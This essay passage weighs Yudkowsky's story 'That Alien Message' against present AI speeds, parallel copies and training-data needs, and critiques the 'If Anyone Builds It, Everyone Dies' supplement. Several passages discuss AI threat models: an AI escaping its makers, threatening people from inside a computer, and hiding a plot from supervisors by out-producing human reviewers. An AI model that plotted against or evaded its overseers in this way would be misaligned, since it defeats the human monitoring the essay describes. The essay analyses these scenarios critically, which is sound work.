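| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 10 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 71 | 13 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 15 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 25 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 40 | 250 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 200 | 1,200 |

The figures change with the load on a company's computers and with how fast a service it chooses to sell. Artificial Analysis got only 54 tokens a second from GPT-6 Astra (Max) in another measurement. The multiples are also inexact as speed-up factors, because a model may write pages of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, or recall in one token a fact that a person would have to look up.

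Still, they are far below the story's factor of 6 × 10¹⁰. At a factor of 80, a subjective century takes 15 months of wall-clock time. Makers who met regularly to discuss what their AI was doing could hold many meetings in that time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that much higher speeds are possible in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. They then suppose that a computer needs 1,000 switching steps, one after another, to do the work of one firing. Taking a billion steps a second, the speed-up is

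1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

This estimate is more careful than Kuipers's comparison of the parts, because it allows for long sequences of steps. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take, and that researchers don't agree on how much computation goes into whether a neuron fires. The estimate is about what hardware could do with the right software, and present software is far from that. GPT-6 Astra takes about 14 milliseconds per token, enough time for a chip running at a billion cycles a second to go through 14 million cycles. Much of this time is spent fetching numbers from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of the numbers it learned in training for every token it writes.

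### Why a thousand copies are not a thousandfold speed-up

Companies can also run many copies of a model at once, but this is as good as making one copy think faster only when the work divides into independent parts, such as checking a thousand genes. A proof might instead have 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a mathematician a month. She would finish in just over eight years, and a mind 80 times as fast would finish in under six weeks. A thousand mathematicians of ordinary speed would still need about eight years, unless some of them could guess the later steps in advance.

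Present AI runs as many copies with a modest speed-up, whereas the story's crew of nine does very little in parallel but has an enormous amount of time.

But many copies of an AI can overwhelm a human supervisor just as well as one very fast AI can. One copy of GPT-6 Astra writing day and night would keep 40 people reading full time, and a thousand copies would need 40,000 readers. An AI's makers could therefore miss a plot at a far lower speed-up than the one in the story. They can have other AI models do the reading, if they trust those models to report what they find.

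### What present models learned from

The humans in Yudkowsky's story learn a great deal from very little data, while present models have needed a huge amount. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is very roughly 27 trillion words. A person reading without a break would need more than 200,000 years to get through that much. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on small amounts of text, set their upper limit at 100 million words because a child hears fewer than that by the age of 13. Qwen3's training set was about 270,000 times that limit.

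The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because children also learn by looking, touching and being corrected, and no 13-year-old knows as much law, medicine and programming. The gap also depends partly on how people train the models. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train on only 200 million tokens if computing power were unlimited. They went over the same text many times, used much stronger safeguards against overfitting and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that this would match the usual method trained on about five times as much data. A fivefold saving would still leave Qwen3 needing tens of thousands of times as many words as a child.

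In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, an organisation that studies how advanced AI might arrive, describes what this dependence means for research. The essay uses the transformer network as an example. A human researcher could learn the idea from the original paper, but today's models learned it from an enormous number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a technique of similar importance, no such material will exist, so the next model may understand it less well than the transformer unless somebody generates millions of training examples. The essay calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

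Forethought nevertheless expects AI to eventually learn as efficiently as people. Human brains show that this is possible, and a good learning method often works far outside its original field. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games. Models already learn much more efficiently from new material in a conversation or a game than in training, which fits the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. This forecast is reasonable, but Forethought also considers it unclear how much the efficiency of training from scratch has improved so far.

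Present AI is almost the wrong kind of example for the inference claim. If a chatbot mentioned general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, it would be recalling the theory from its training text, so its answer would show nothing about what the frames contain. These models are also likely to be weakest on subjects people haven't written about, which is where the story's humans do their best work.

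The escape claim is different, because an AI trained on the human record can skip most of the inference. The humans in the story need about four million years to learn the aliens' psychology and work out their network. A current model is trained on novels, psychology textbooks, network manuals and chemistry papers before anyone gives it a task. That training may include little about the particular person supervising it, but it gives the model a far better start than the humans had. It also helps the model's makers, because a model trained on human text usually reasons in a language they can read.

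### The argument in Yudkowsky's recent work

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky again used the image of a fast civilisation in a box. He asked readers to picture an entire alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and is at first confined to computers. This reverses the roles in the story, since the aliens now represent the AI and the humans represent themselves.

According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, another page of the supplement, the book discusses how an AI can threaten people when it is "stuck inside a computer". Yudkowsky and Soares also repeat the inference claim in the supplement. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they again use Einstein as an example of someone who deduced a great deal from little data. But they accept that even very intelligent minds must sometimes wait for results, just as a shopper who travels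 by car instead of by horse still spends as long inside the shop.

They add that fast minds would work on whatever was delaying them. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and machines. This is evidence that people can shorten a delay, although the whole project still took 13 years. They also suggest that fast minds could avoid some tests by building a device that works whichever of ten guesses is right. Engineers did something like this when they prepared a GPS satellite to run with or without Einstein's corrections. The method fails if the right answer is not among the ten guesses, and a mind in an unfamiliar world can't be sure that it is.

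The supplement's example of a harmless delay is less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, the eclipse of 1919. They say the wait did not block any real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. But Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was under four years. The eight years count from 1911, when he used an earlier theory to predict that the Sun would bend starlight by only half the correct amount. Astronomers went to observe an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. If they had succeeded, their result would have contradicted Einstein's prediction while he was still looking for the right equations.

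### Can a story be evidence?

In October 2007, seven months before the story, Yudkowsky published "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He complained that people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* treat a film as if it were a real event. Authors have to choose one outcome for each event, while forecasters should consider many and say how likely each one is. He illustrated this mismatch with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

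By that standard, the aliens' defeat in *That Alien Message* shouldn't make anyone think AI is more dangerous. Yudkowsky chose to make the aliens dim, to make their physics easy to guess and to have the first nanomachine work.

A story can still help refute a claim that something is impossible. One counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to refute the claim that no mind could learn anything about an unknown world from a stream of bits. But an invented counterexample counts only if it could really happen, and authors can also describe impossible things, such as perpetual motion machines. Readers can check how the analysts find the grid, and contestants have since done much the same with real files, but Yudkowsky leaves out the arguments the humans use to persuade the aliens, so readers can't check that part.

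Readers of Frost's script also argued about this. One defender thought that nobody should reason by analogy. People who do, he said, carry "a little bag of stories" and act as if the closest match were happening again. He suspected that Yudkowsky wrote partly for such people and expected more careful readers to use the story only to test their own ideas. Another reader would have accepted a fanciful tale of one possible future, but he thought this one reflected Yudkowsky's firm belief that AI ability would rise very fast and without warning. A third called the story a poor analogy for AI risk but a fair illustration of why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be a problem if people took no serious countermeasures. The story supports this more limited conclusion better than it supports Yudkowsky's.

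Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint about the book, whose middle part is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that trained it and eventually causes human extinction. They say they expected evidence and found mostly parables and analogies. They run a company that builds training tasks for AI, so they have a business interest in the dispute, but their objection is fair. Sable's story may convince a reader that such an escape is possible, but the claim in the book's title, that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, needs evidence about what is likely.
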